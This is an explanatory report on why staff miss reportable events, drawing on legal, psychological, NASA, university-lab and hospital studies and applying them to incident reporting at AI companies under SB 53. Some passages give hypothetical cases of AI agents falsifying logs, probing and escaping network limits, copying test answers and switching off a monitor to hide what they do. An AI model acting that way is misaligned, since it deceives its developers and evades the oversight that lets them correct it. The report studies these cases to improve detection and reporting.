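
To measure how often people overlook the law, researchers need to count legal problems without relying on people to recognise them. Hazel Genn's *Paths to Justice* (1999), an influential British study of what people do about such problems, provided the usual definition. A problem is "justiciable" if it raises legal issues, whether or not the person recognises them and whether or not anyone uses the legal system to deal with it. Similarly, an event can be reportable whether or not anyone recognises it as such or reports it.

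Genn found that the type of problem influenced whether people sought advice more than other factors did. In a survey reported in Legal Futures' *Only 5% of people with legal problems seek advice from solicitor*, 43% of people whose relationship had broken down obtained legal advice, compared with 10% of those with a problem over education or benefits.

In *Accessing Justice in the Contemporary USA*, Sandefur (2014) studied how people describe their problems. In 2013, interviewers visited a random sample of 668 adults in a medium-sized Midwestern city and asked about 98 situations with a legal side, such as evictions, disputed bills and trouble over wages. The interviewers called them "situations you may have experienced", so participants could report a legal issue without recognising it as one. Two-thirds of the participants had experienced at least one of these situations in the previous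 18 months.

The interviewers then offered a list of descriptions for one situation chosen at random, and people could pick as many as they liked. Participants called 9% of the situations legal and 4% criminal. They described 56% as bad luck, part of life or part of God's plan, and 21% as private, family or community matters.

Being harmed did not make people much more likely to see a situation as legal. Participants said 47% of the situations had led to consequences such as lost income, fear or damage to their health. Even if these included every situation they called legal, at least 38% of all situations had harmed someone who did not see a legal problem.

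People were also more likely to use a lawyer, or consider it, in situations they called legal (39%) than in others (14%). But the interviews took place after the events, so some people may have started to call a problem legal because they had already spoken to a lawyer. Cost seems to have been a smaller obstacle than many reformers assume. Among the cases where people sought no outside advice, they mentioned cost in 17% and saw no need for advice in 46%.

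Surveys in England and Wales in 2010 and 2012 produced similar figures. Balmer and colleagues report that respondents called 11% of their problems legal, 47% bad luck and 18% bureaucratic.

Pleasence and colleagues used invented problems to separate the effect of the label "legal" from that of severity. They recruited 1,031 people in the UK through an online reward scheme, so the sample was younger, more male and better educated than the population. Each participant rated the severity of 30 problems, then described ten of them and said where they would go for help. Participants described as legal almost 80% of problems involving divorce, clinical negligence or an injury caused by someone else, but only slightly more than 30% of those involving homelessness or children's education.

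People were more likely to choose a lawyer for more severe problems, but the legal label made a much larger difference. The table shows the estimated share who would choose a lawyer, from the statistical model Pleasence and colleagues fitted to the answers.

| Severity, on a scale from 0 to 550 | Person calls the problem legal | Person does not |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.3% | 5.0% |
| 400 | 46.6% | 8.3% |

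People were about four times as likely to choose a lawyer for a mild problem they called legal as for a severe problem they did not call legal. Something similar could happen at an AI company, where an engineer who considers an incident severe will probably seek help from whoever handles severe technical faults rather than from a lawyer.

In the newest of these experiments, Balmer and colleagues gave 1,803 American adults short descriptions of money disputes with a tax authority, an employer or a relative handling an estate. Participants considered 78.4% of the disputes to be legal matters, a very different result from those of the other experiments. The share rose with the amount at stake, which ranged from $500 to $50,000.

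Part of the gap between 78% and Sandefur's 9% may come from the question. Balmer and colleagues asked directly whether the dispute was a legal matter, while Sandefur's participants chose from a list that offered "bad luck" as well as "legal". But Pleasence and colleagues also used a list, and their participants still called many invented problems legal. The studies covered different mixes of problems, but people also seem to recognise legal problems more easily in a researcher's tidy description than in their own lives. If so, an AI company that tests its engineers with written scenarios will overestimate how many would recognise the same events at work.

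Balmer and colleagues also varied who had made the mistake. Fault alone did not affect the answers, contrary to their expectation. Participants were more likely to call the dispute legal only when the other side was at fault and owed them money. With $7,500 at stake, 83.5% did so in that case, compared with about 78% in the other combinations. The researchers suggest that people may play down the legal side of their own mistakes. This would matter for engineers, who often investigate faults in systems they built, but a difference of about five percentage points is weak evidence for it.

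### What people think the law says

Even people who realise that the law applies may be wrong about what it requires. *Bargaining with Imperfect Information* (Kim, 1997) reports a 1996 survey of 337 people claiming unemployment benefits in and around St. Louis, Missouri. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss a worker for almost any reason, or none, under a rule called employment at will. Exceptions include discrimination and some forms of retaliation.

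Participants read about eight dismissals and judged whether each was lawful. They were instructed to assume that there was no employment contract and no illegal discrimination.

| Reason for the dismissal | Missouri law at the time | Share who thought it unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| The employer dislikes the worker | Lawful | 89.0% |
| The employer wrongly believes the worker stole money | Lawful | 87.2% |
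| The employer wants a cheaper replacement | Lawful | 82.2% |
| The worker told a supervisor about a colleague's theft | Lawful | 79.2% |
| The worker told a government agency about fire-safety violations | Unlawful | 88.7% |
| The worker refused to take part in illegal billing | Unlawful | 87.2% |
| There is not enough work | Lawful | 18.7% |
| The worker performs badly | Lawful | 7.7% |

Participants answered as if the law required a fair reason for dismissing someone. They did well on the two unlawful dismissals because the law there matches most people's sense of fairness, but did badly where the two differ. Fewer than 10% of participants correctly answered more than half of the questions, excluding the two about dismissals with an obvious business reason.

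A plain written statement did not correct the mistake. Kim asked about a company whose personnel manual reserved the right to dismiss employees "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause", and 62.6% still thought it would be unlawful for the company to replace someone with a cheaper worker. AI companies should not expect staff to learn a reporting rule just because it appears in a policy.

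Kim repeated the survey in other states for *Norms, Learning, and Law* (1999) and compared three states whose exceptions to employment at will differed widely. The answers were very similar in all three. People who had lost a job, had hired and fired others, or had worked for many years were not significantly more accurate. Kim attributes the errors to workers confusing the law with the norms they expect employers to follow.

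People who use their sense of right and wrong as a guide to the law will imagine legal rules against things that are merely unfair, as Kim's participants did. They will probably also miss duties attached to events that seem neither wrong nor harmful. An engineer who finds that an agent falsified a log during a test may be more amused than alarmed, because nobody was hurt, but the falsification could be part of a critical safety incident under SB 53's deception category. The engineer might worry much more about a chatbot that insults a grieving customer, which none of the American definitions would cover.

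Kim's survey supports only half of this prediction. Every scenario involved someone losing a job, so the answers do not show how people judge a harmless event that the law requires them to report. The other half is consistent with the responses of the nurses who did not count a corrected chart error as a near miss, but they are a few people in one qualitative study.

People who are mistaken about the law do not always break it. *Do People Know the Law?* (2021), Benjamin van Rooij's review of research on laypeople and professionals, treats legal knowledge as a core part of compliance but concludes that the link between the two may not be simple or linear (quoted in Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review*, 2021). Many people obey laws against theft without having read them because they think stealing is wrong. Conscience is less useful for a technical reporting duty, since few people feel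 guilty about failing to tell a state emergency office about a falsified log.

### How far this applies to engineers

Most of these studies concern people who could have made a claim for themselves, so Sandefur's 9% does not estimate the share of reportable events an engineer would recognise. An injured person who blames someone has a reason to pursue the matter, because a claim may bring compensation. An engineer who sees an agent reach an outside network has usually suffered no injury. There may be nobody to blame except a colleague or the model, and reporting creates extra work. On motive alone, engineers seem likely to do worse than the people in the surveys.

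They also have the advantage of an employer that has lawyers and can train them. Some evidence suggests that exposure to law makes a difference. In a survey reported in the Legal Services Board's *How People Resolve ‘Legal’ Problems*, 6% of respondents had studied law, had worked as a lawyer, legal adviser or law teacher, or had a partner who had done so. These respondents were less likely to do nothing about a problem and more likely to seek advice. However, they probably had much more exposure to law than an hour of compliance training provides, and people who study law or choose a partner who has may differ from others to begin with.

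Balmer and colleagues cite studies in which teachers, school administrators and health professionals had poor knowledge of the law governing their own work, despite their professional training. The topics included doctors' knowledge of the rules on withdrawing life-sustaining treatment and orthodontists' understanding of informed consent. These professionals resemble AI engineers more than the tenants and debtors in most surveys do, because they are well educated, work for organisations that can hire lawyers, and owe duties to others. They also had an advantage that engineers lack, since much of the law on consent and treatment is decades old, whereas SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

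Engineers probably sort events under familiar labels too, as Sandefur's participants did when they spoke of bad luck. An engineer might call an event a bug, a false alarm, a flaky test or a misconfigured server. Each label may be accurate, and each usually comes with a routine. Someone queues a bug for repair, or adjusts the monitor after a false alarm. Once the routine is complete, nobody has a reason to reconsider what kind of event it was.

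Events often reach engineers already labelled. Balmer and colleagues point out that a person facing a legal claim receives it "pre-characterised" by whoever made it and has to respond on those terms. Monitoring software does something similar when it classifies an alert as a network fault or a capacity problem. An engineer who sees an alert about "unexpected outbound traffic" may just close the connection, but might respond differently if the same facts were labelled "model reached an outside system".

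Balmer and colleagues also suggest that people are less likely to think of law when another profession, such as accounting or human resources, already handles the type of problem they face. At an AI developer, security staff and reliability engineers fill that role, and they may fix a problem so well that no one else seems to be needed.

One solution is to stop relying on people to recognise legal problems. In *What makes people think a problem is legal* (2026), Balmer argues that services should not depend on people walking through "a door marked 'legal'". Citizens Advice, a British charity that helps with debt, housing and benefits, is one service that people can use without seeing their problem as legal. In the surveys from England and Wales, 19% of people who called their problem legal used a lawyer, compared with 7% of those who did not, but they were no more likely to use advice services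 like Citizens Advice. An AI company could similarly ask engineers to send any case of a model acting outside its permitted environment to a named team, which would decide whether the law requires a report.

But few people may use such a service. In the same surveys, people took only 5% of their problems to advice services, whether or not they called the problem legal.

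## Why engineers in routine work miss unusual events

On-call engineers are better placed to notice trouble than the tenants and debtors in the legal surveys, because it is their job and they have training, tools and time for it. But researchers have seen equally well-prepared people, including radiologists, rocket engineers and university chemists, look at an unusual event and take it for ordinary work. The researchers' explanations differ, and each leads to different expectations about which AI events a developer's staff will miss.

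### Rare events

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain the thing a person is looking for.

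*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes in observers when targets are rare. It used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity (how well a person can tell targets from everything else) from criterion (how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target). When targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while sensitivity did not reliably change.

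An invented example shows why a careful engineer might behave the same way. Suppose the engineer scores every odd event for strangeness. Scores for ordinary events average 0 and scores for reportable events average 3, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The engineer escalates every event that scores above a cut-off, called the criterion. Out of 10,000 events, 100 are reportable.

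| Cut-off | Reportable events missed | Ordinary events escalated | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 of 100 | 661 of 9,900 | 668 |
| 3.03 | 51 of 100 | 12 of 9,900 | 63 |

The cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes is *d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*, where *d* is the distance between the two averages and *p* is the share of events that are reportable. When *d* is 3, the cut-off is 1.5 if half of all events are reportable and 3.03 if 1% are. In the 1% case, an engineer who tries to be right as often as possible will miss about half of the reportable events, even if their skill and attention have not declined.

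The formula weights a missed event and a needless escalation equally. If a miss were 99 times as bad, the best cut-off would return to 1.5. But an engineer who hears complaints about needless escalations and nothing about missed events has little reason to give misses that much weight.

People may do even worse when targets are much rarer than 1%. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* examined millions of searches in a game where players screened airport baggage. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the difference.

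Professional experience seems to offer little protection against missing rare events. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a test of trained mammogram readers by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe. The readers missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a setting where it was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for airport screeners and drivers watching for road hazards, and calls the effect stubborn.

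The average shift may be smaller than 1.8 standard deviations, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when researchers do not publish weak results. Caruso and colleagues also could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

Psychologists also disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compares searches by 60 people for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributes most of the misses to wandering attention. Shorter shifts might help a distracted engineer, but an attentive engineer with a strict criterion for what counts as unusual would still dismiss the event.

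These experiments used pictures, whereas AI engineers mostly read alerts and logs. Some of the differences favour the engineers. Volunteers answer within seconds and move on, but they can catch their mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last answer. Engineers can similarly recheck their work by reopening a log. Monitoring software also does much of the initial searching, so the relevant prevalence for an on-call engineer is the share of alerts that are reportable, which may be higher than the share of log entries that are.

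Other differences make the engineer's task harder. The volunteers knew what a tool looked like, but a model that deceives its developer has no standard appearance. When people search for both particular objects, such as one toy rabbit, and whole categories, such as furniture, they miss items from the categories much more often. They can also overlook something conspicuous but unexpected. In one experiment, 20 of 24 radiologists failed to report a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan. Reportable events may also be far rarer than the targets in most of these experiments, few of which used target rates below 1%. Anthropic found only a handful of break-ins among roughly 141,000 test runs.

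Depending on the feedback they get, engineers could become stricter or more lenient about what they count as reportable. Many experiments tell volunteers after every picture whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift towards strictness in those experiments. They warn that such experiments may overstate the effect in workplaces with little immediate feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead start to count borderline cases as members of a category when it becomes rare. On-call engineers soon learn that an alert was false but may never learn that an event they dismissed was reportable. This uneven feedback probably makes them stricter, although experiments with pictures cannot show by how much.

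### Anomalies that become normal

People sometimes disregard a warning they have seen many times, and rarity doesn't explain why. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

In January 1986, the O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed. Hot gas burned through the booster, and all seven crew members died. NASA had known for years that gas was damaging these seals, so its launch decisions looked reckless to outsiders. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan recalling that members of the presidential commission took NASA's formal waivers as proof that officials were casually waiving safety requirements. Vaughan came to think that these decisions had seemed normal to people inside NASA.

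The seals went through the same cycle again and again:

1. A flight or test produced a sign of danger, such as damage to an O-ring.
2. Officials formally acknowledged the danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. Officials formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

Each review compared the new evidence with what the previous review had accepted, instead of with the original standard. Between 1977 and 1986, NASA's standard for acceptable performance therefore went from conservative to very risky, without the agency realising how far it had moved. Engineers tried to fix the problem, for example by adding heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the shuttle kept returning, so the fixes seemed to work and NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

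The night before the Challenger launch, engineers from the company that built the boosters warned NASA in a teleconference that cold weather made it unsafe to fly. NASA had accepted damaged seals for years, so the engineers had to show why this flight was different, and they did not have enough data to persuade its managers.

The main criticism of Vaughan's account is that it excuses the managers too easily. Critics accept the evidence that NASA followed its procedures and that people there widely believed the seals were safe. But they ask why normalisation could not have made misconduct easier at NASA, since Vaughan concedes that it can do so in other organisations. Another objection is that managers who put the crew's safety first would have given more weight to the engineers' resistance, so the launch was not a routine or inevitable mistake.

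This criticism is strongest for the final night, when engineers recognised the danger and said so. Vaughan's account is more convincing for the preceding years, when reviewers repeatedly looked at damage and accepted it. The distinction affects the remedy, because the threat of punishment might deter a manager who hears a clear warning and overrides it, but Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that it does not deter people whose deviance has come to seem normal and acceptable.

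Drift is also easier to see after a disaster. Engineers everywhere investigate an anomaly, decide that it is harmless and stop worrying about it, and they are usually right. A single case chosen because it ended badly cannot show how often they are wrong. But NASA did repeat the pattern. It had grown used to insulating foam coming loose on earlier shuttle flights, and in 2003 it lost Columbia after foam struck the wing.

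At an AI company, drift might begin with a test in which an agent tries to contact an outside address and a firewall blocks it. Someone opens a ticket, the team confirms that the firewall worked, and testing continues. After fifty similar tickets, the team expects agents to probe the network and turns off the alert. When an agent later gets a small amount of data through, the engineer compares this with the fifty blocked attempts and sees only a slight difference, even though it is a large departure from the original rule that agents should have no outside contact at all.

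### Labels and divided work

Drift can happen within a single team, but events can also go unrecognised because several teams each see part of them. Vaughan found this at NASA too. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book for people who work on patient safety, lists knowledge scattered across silos, and secrecy within them, as a cause of the Challenger disaster.

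In a technical company, the label on an event usually determines which team receives it. Suppose an agent switches off a monitor, overloads a server and copies the answers to its test. The monitoring team gets a bug ticket and restarts the monitor, the infrastructure team gets an outage ticket and adds capacity, and the evaluation team gets a cheating ticket, discards the score and reruns the test. Each team has done its job, but none has been asked whether the model disabled the monitor to hide what it was doing, which is the question under SB 53's deception category. The label "cheating" is especially likely to mislead, because staff then treat the model's conduct as a problem with the measurement.

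The most detailed evidence on how divided knowledge hides a problem comes from a case of chemical waste disposal in Huising and Silbey's *Governing the gap* (2011). Between 2001 and 2007, a team of ethnographers observed a large American research university, which they call Eastern, as it introduced a new safety system for its more than 500 laboratories. Eastern's new safety coordinators tried to find out which liquids scientists could pour down the sink.

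The answers conflicted. The university had separate specialists for radiation, biological hazards, industrial hygiene, general safety and the environment. One coordinator warned the others about relying on a biosafety specialist, who knew that field well but tended to overlook the rules on sewers and waste. Some scientists were pouring chemicals down small drains because of what a coordinator called "alchemy in the basement", the belief that equipment there purified the chemicals.

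Specialists had once allowed scientists in one old building to pour away more waste than others could, because the building treated its waste water. They didn't explain that the permission depended on the building, so scientists who moved kept the habit and taught it to their students. Several buildings from the 1960s also had tanks that neutralised acid, but forty years of renovations had removed some tanks and disconnected others. No single person could explain all this to the coordinators, so they had to question scientists, specialists and maintenance staff and study the buildings' blueprints.

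Something similar could happen with an exception to a security rule. An engineer might let agents in one test environment use the internet because another control there limits what the agents can do. If a colleague copies the settings to an environment without that control, both engineers may believe the arrangement is approved. The network reviewer will see permitted traffic, and anyone reviewing the agents will assume that the network contains them.

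The case of Eastern's drains is only an analogy for an AI incident. The coordinators had years to investigate a standing practice, while an on-call team may have hours to understand an event. Still, it shows that an organisation can have all the relevant facts, and experts in every relevant field, without anyone seeing the problem.

### Regulation in the laboratory

Eastern introduced its new system because of an inspection in 1999. The university had no record of a spill, a radioactive leak or a toxic emission, but in five days inspectors from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recorded more than 3,000 violations. The university and the EPA considered all but one minor. The serious failure was that laboratories followed different practices and nobody could say who was responsible for what.

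In a settlement with the agency, Eastern agreed to build a management system that made scientists responsible for compliance in their own laboratories. It appointed coordinators in the academic departments to inspect the laboratories and advise the scientists. Most of the coordinators had worked in a laboratory but had little specialist knowledge of hazards or law.

The written guidance did not help the scientists much. One checklist had an item on whether chemicals were "stored appropriately when not in use", but it did not define "appropriately" or specify whether a five-minute break counted as "not in use". City rules required clear corridors, and the scientists wanted to know how many feet that meant. A safety specialist replied that it depended on the corridor, the people who used it and the building.

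The coordinators noticed these gaps between rule and practice, while the scientists and specialists mostly worked around them. Huising and Silbey identify three conditions that made this possible:

- The EPA was going to return, so the coordinators expected someone from outside to check the results.
- They had few fixed duties and a lot of unscheduled time, which they used to follow up odd questions.
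- Nobody supervised them closely, so they could question anyone, including staff at other universities.

The coordinators' inexperience probably helped too. The specialists could judge a corridor by eye and had never needed to explain their reasons. The coordinators had to ask for a rule they could repeat to a scientist, and they learned that no such rule existed.

The coordinators also compared cases. A senior administrator had set up a weekly meeting where they could complain about difficult scientists, but within half an hour of the first meeting they were exchanging information instead. An oddity in one laboratory might mean nothing to a coordinator until she learned that other departments had it too. After investigating the drains, the coordinators had a sticker placed above sinks across the university, listing 11 categories of substances that scientists could pour away, with instructions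 to bottle everything else. The specialists objected that no single rule could suit every laboratory. In the seventh year after the settlement, the EPA returned and declared the university compliant.

Huising and Silbey call the three conditions necessary, but a study of one university cannot establish that. They did not study a similar university where coordinators lacked free time or expected no inspection. The conditions were not sufficient even at Eastern, where a few coordinators never joined the group and some of those left within months. The account is still discouraging for on-call work, because an engineer with a queue of alerts has hardly any unscheduled time and usually finishes with one alert before having a chance to compare it with anyone else's.

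Staff also differ in whether they see a regulator as someone worth consulting. *Governing Inside the Organization* (Gray and Silbey, 2014) combined three projects conducted between 2001 and 2010. Gray worked for five months as a production worker in a Canadian steel plant and interviewed 158 truck drivers at American truck stops. Silbey's team contributed the fieldwork at Eastern and 281 interviews with university staff. People in these workplaces saw regulators as a threat, an ally or an obstacle, depending on their own expertise, how freely they could work and how often they met a regulator.

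Workers with little freedom tended to see outsiders as a threat. When outsiders toured the steel plant, the machines had their safety guards on and the floors were clean. The next day, the guards were off and there was oil on the floors again. These workers knew what the rules required, so they were hiding violations rather than failing to recognise them. By contrast, managers at Eastern who regularly met the EPA's lawyers came to see them as allies and asked them for advice.

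Professors had expertise and freedom but rarely met a regulator, and they usually saw regulation as an obstacle. One chemist argued that the laws were "not relevant" to a laboratory that created new substances with unknown hazards. Another scientist ridiculed a rule that all jars must have caps, because some acids explode in a tightly capped jar. He or she also asked whether having 72 of 75 jars capped would count as a violation. Senior scientists avoided calling the compliance staff until there was an accident.

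AI engineers seem to have most in common with the professors. They are experts who build systems with poorly understood hazards, and few of them meet a regulator. If they share the professors' attitude, they will investigate a strange but harmless event themselves and contact the compliance team only after someone is hurt. They would then fail to report events such as those in SB 53's deception category, which does not require any harm. Gray and Silbey only hypothesise that these attitudes are linked to compliance, because their data did not let them test it.

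They do cite a comparison that suggests contact between ranks can change how staff apply a rule. Katherine Kellogg studied two similar hospitals after a new rule limited trainee surgeons to 80 hours a week. In one, staff of different ranks met in places such as lunchrooms and came to a common understanding of the rule, and the trainees' hours fell. The other had no such meeting places, and the long hours continued.

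### Telling the explanations apart

If these explanations apply to AI developers, they should leave different traces in a company's records.

| Explanation | Events that staff are most likely to miss | What the records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Kinds of event they have seldom or never met | Someone looked at clear signs and dismissed them, but caught similar events once these became common | Staff miss familiar kinds of event just as often |
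| Drift | A slightly worse version of something that has happened many times without harm | Earlier tickets or reviews accepted milder versions | Nobody had accepted anything similar before |
| Labels and divided work | Events that leave signs with several teams | Each team closed its own ticket correctly, and nobody compared the tickets | One person had all the facts and still saw nothing unusual |
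| Distance from regulators | Harmless events that experts can explain and fix themselves | Engineers investigated thoroughly but told no lawyer or compliance officer until someone was hurt or an outsider asked | Engineers promptly refer strange events that have harmed nobody |

The best way to distinguish rarity from drift is to compare how staff handled similar events over time. If staff miss events because they are rare, they should miss the earliest cases and improve as they see more. If the cause is drift, they should review the earliest case most carefully and later ones less and less. A company that finds several similar events in its logs can check which pattern fits by reading the tickets in date order.

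The explanations also concern different steps between an event and a report. A strict criterion or a drifting standard stops an engineer from noticing that anything is abnormal. Divided work and distance from regulators can keep engineers from recognising that an event is reportable, even when everyone involved knows that something strange has happened. More than one of these causes can affect the same event, for instance when a team has grown used to its own part of a problem and has never seen the rest.

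Tickets and messages written at the time are better evidence for these comparisons than later interviews. An engineer who now knows that an event was serious may remember the early signs as clearer than they were. An engineer who honestly failed to recognise the event would then seem to have chosen not to report it.

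## How often staff miss reportable events in older industries

Researchers and auditors have compared staff reports with independent records, using patients' charts to check for harm in American hospitals and insurance claims to check for injuries at work. They have also found unreported defects in nuclear plants and unreported injuries from medical devices, but had no total number of such events to compare them with.

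### Harm to hospital patients

A US regulation requires hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to "track medical errors and adverse patient events" and analyse their causes. It does not define an adverse patient event or require hospitals to send their findings to anyone. Most hospitals rely on staff to file incident reports.

For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the records, and physicians then read 420 cases that needed a closer look. The physicians found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had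 captured each event, and received answers for 293. Staff had reported 40 of those 293 events, or about 14%.

Staff were no better at reporting the worst events. They reported only 2 of the 18 that caused death or permanent disability. The unreported cases included four in which blood-thinning drugs led to fatal bleeding. Staff reported none of the five events that were on a national list of "serious reportable events" that is well known in medicine.

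For each unreported event, hospital administrators judged whether they would have expected staff to recognise it as reportable.

| Outcome | Share of all harm events |
|---|---|
| Staff reported the event | 14% |
| Staff probably did not perceive it as reportable | 62% |
| Staff usually report this kind of event but did not this time | 25% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The most common reasons administrators gave for the 62% were that staff could see no error (12% of all events) and that the harm was an expected outcome or side effect (also 12%). It seems that many staff think incident reports are for mistakes, so they don't report harm when they see no mistake. Others had grown used to the harm. Staff reported only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, which are a common cause of infection. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events Toolkit* also notes that clinical staff often fail to acknowledge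 harm because it is so routine, which resembles what Vaughan found at NASA.

The 62% includes some events that should not count as failures of recognition. In 5% of all events, symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home, so staff may have had nothing to see. Another 9% were not on the hospital's mandatory reporting list, so they may not have been reportable under its rules. Excluding these two groups, staff failed to recognise 48 of every 86 remaining events, or about 56%.

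Even that figure depends on the administrators, mostly risk managers and patient safety officers, who were explaining other people's behaviour about two years after the event. A nurse who kept quiet for fear of blame would probably not have told them, and it is more comfortable for a hospital to say that staff didn't realise they should report an event than that they were afraid to. HHS OIG also warns that hospitals may have lost some reports or withheld them because of legal liability, in which case staff reported more than 14%.

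The administrators' instructions probably made reportable events harder for staff to recognise. HHS OIG interviewed administrators at the 34 hospitals where staff had reported an event. All the administrators expected staff to report any harm, and even circumstances that could lead to harm, but none of the hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report. When interviewers raised specific events, the administrators conceded that staff may often be confused about what counts as harm.

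HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of the events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals missed 49% of these 266, and HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. They definitely captured the other 94, or 35%. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, attributes many of the misses to narrow definitions of harm.

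The increase from 14% to at least 35% in ten years may not mean that staff became much better at recognising harm, because the later study also counted events that hospitals captured through surveillance systems other than incident reports. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time monitoring of patients (40%). Hospitals may instead have come to depend less on a nurse deciding to file a report.

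Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. These made up about 23% of all harm events. Staff did not record another 18% of the missed events because doing so was not standard practice. The 23% is much lower than the 62% from 2008, but the two studies sorted the reasons differently, so the drop may not be real. Severity again made no difference to whether hospitals captured an event. Teaching hospitals missed more than others, possibly because they provide more complex care.

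### Captured events that the government never heard about

Hospitals did not have to report most of these events externally, so the main hospital studies measure whether staff met a duty to report internally. A companion study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), examined external reporting. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires hospitals to report certain infections to a national database, and about half the states require reports of the most serious harm.

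Of the 94 events that hospitals had captured, 15 met one or both sets of criteria. Hospitals reported five.

| Duty | Events that qualified | Events reported |
|---|---|---|
| Federal infection reporting | 9 | 4 |
| State reporting | 8 | 1 |
| Either | 15 | 5 |

Two events qualified under both duties. The events that hospitals did not report to the states included two deaths and two permanent injuries.

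Hospital staff already knew about all 15 events, so failure to notice them cannot explain the missing reports. In the federal cases, hospitals had either wrongly concluded that the event did not meet the criteria or could not establish whether anyone had reported it. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because staff believed the patient already had it on admission, but reviewers found that it had developed more than three days later. Staff had considered the rule and misapplied it, so this was not a failure of recognition. The mistake was also convenient for the hospital, because an infection that a patient already has on admission does not count against it.

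Fifteen events are too few to give a reliable rate. HHS OIG also counted hospitals' "don't know" answers as not reported, although some of those hospitals may have filed a report and kept no record of it.

The study of the 2008 patients had a similar result. According to HHS OIG, state rules required hospitals to report 35 of those 293 events, but hospitals reported three. In most cases, the hospital had not identified the event.

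### Injuries at work

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers about work injuries every year. Employers in the survey must log injuries under rules set by OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, and report each one that keeps someone off work for at least a day after the injury. Researchers can check these reports against claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for treatment and lost wages.

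This comparison has an advantage over the hospital studies because employers usually had a way of knowing about the injuries they left out of the survey. In Washington State, the worker and a doctor file the claim, and the state then notifies the employer.

In *Employer Reasons for Failing to Report Eligible Workers’ Compensation Claims*, Rappin, Wuellner and Bonauto (2016) matched 2,384 eligible claims from 2012 with the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey and found that employers had left out 695, or 29%. Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto, in *Unreported Workers’ Compensation Claims to the BLS Survey*, estimated that Washington employers reported about 70% of claims. Estimates from elsewhere vary widely. Marcum, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness*, cite studies in which the survey missed between 20% and 70% of cases, while *Examining the completeness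 of occupational injury and illness data* mentions research that found only a small undercount.

Rappin and colleagues then asked 103 employers about 171 of the missing claims, one by one. The most common cause of omissions was failure to follow OSHA's record-keeping rules. Some employers kept injured workers on full salary to limit insurance costs, and believed that the missed days therefore did not count. Others recorded no days off when a worker came in despite a doctor's instruction to stay at home. One employer left out a case of carpal tunnel syndrome because it believed that only sudden injuries qualified.

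Some injuries went unreported for reasons other than misunderstanding. One employer, which kept no log, picked "a couple of injuries" from its accident forms. Another thought a worher had avoided telling the company about an injury because the company required a drug test after every accident. In 12 of the 171 claims, the employer refused to accept that work had caused the injury, and ten of those employers were in construction. Some of the claims did not belong in the survey, so 29% is somewhat too high.

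In an earlier study, *Exploring the Relationship Between Employer Recordkeeping and Underreporting*, Wuellner and Bonauto (2014) interviewed the people responsible for injury records at 110 Washington employers and checked whether the employers followed four of OSHA's rules. Only 11 followed all four. Half of the employers that kept a log used OSHA's definition of a recordable case, and the rest used their own. Of the 53 that supervised temporary workers, only 19 recorded those workers' injuries as the rules required. Many of the others assumed the temp agency was responsible for recording them.

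Wuellner and Bonauto compared 68 employers that had reported every eligible claim with 42 that had missed at least one. Ignorance of the rules did not distinguish the two groups, though it would seem to explain the missing reports.

| Practice | Reported every claim | Missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Uses OSHA's definition of a recordable case | 44% | 45% |
| Logs every injury that leads to a medical visit | 24% | 5% |
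| Uses injury figures to judge supervisors or the record-keeper | 13% | 33% |
| Runs more than one shift | 43% | 71% |

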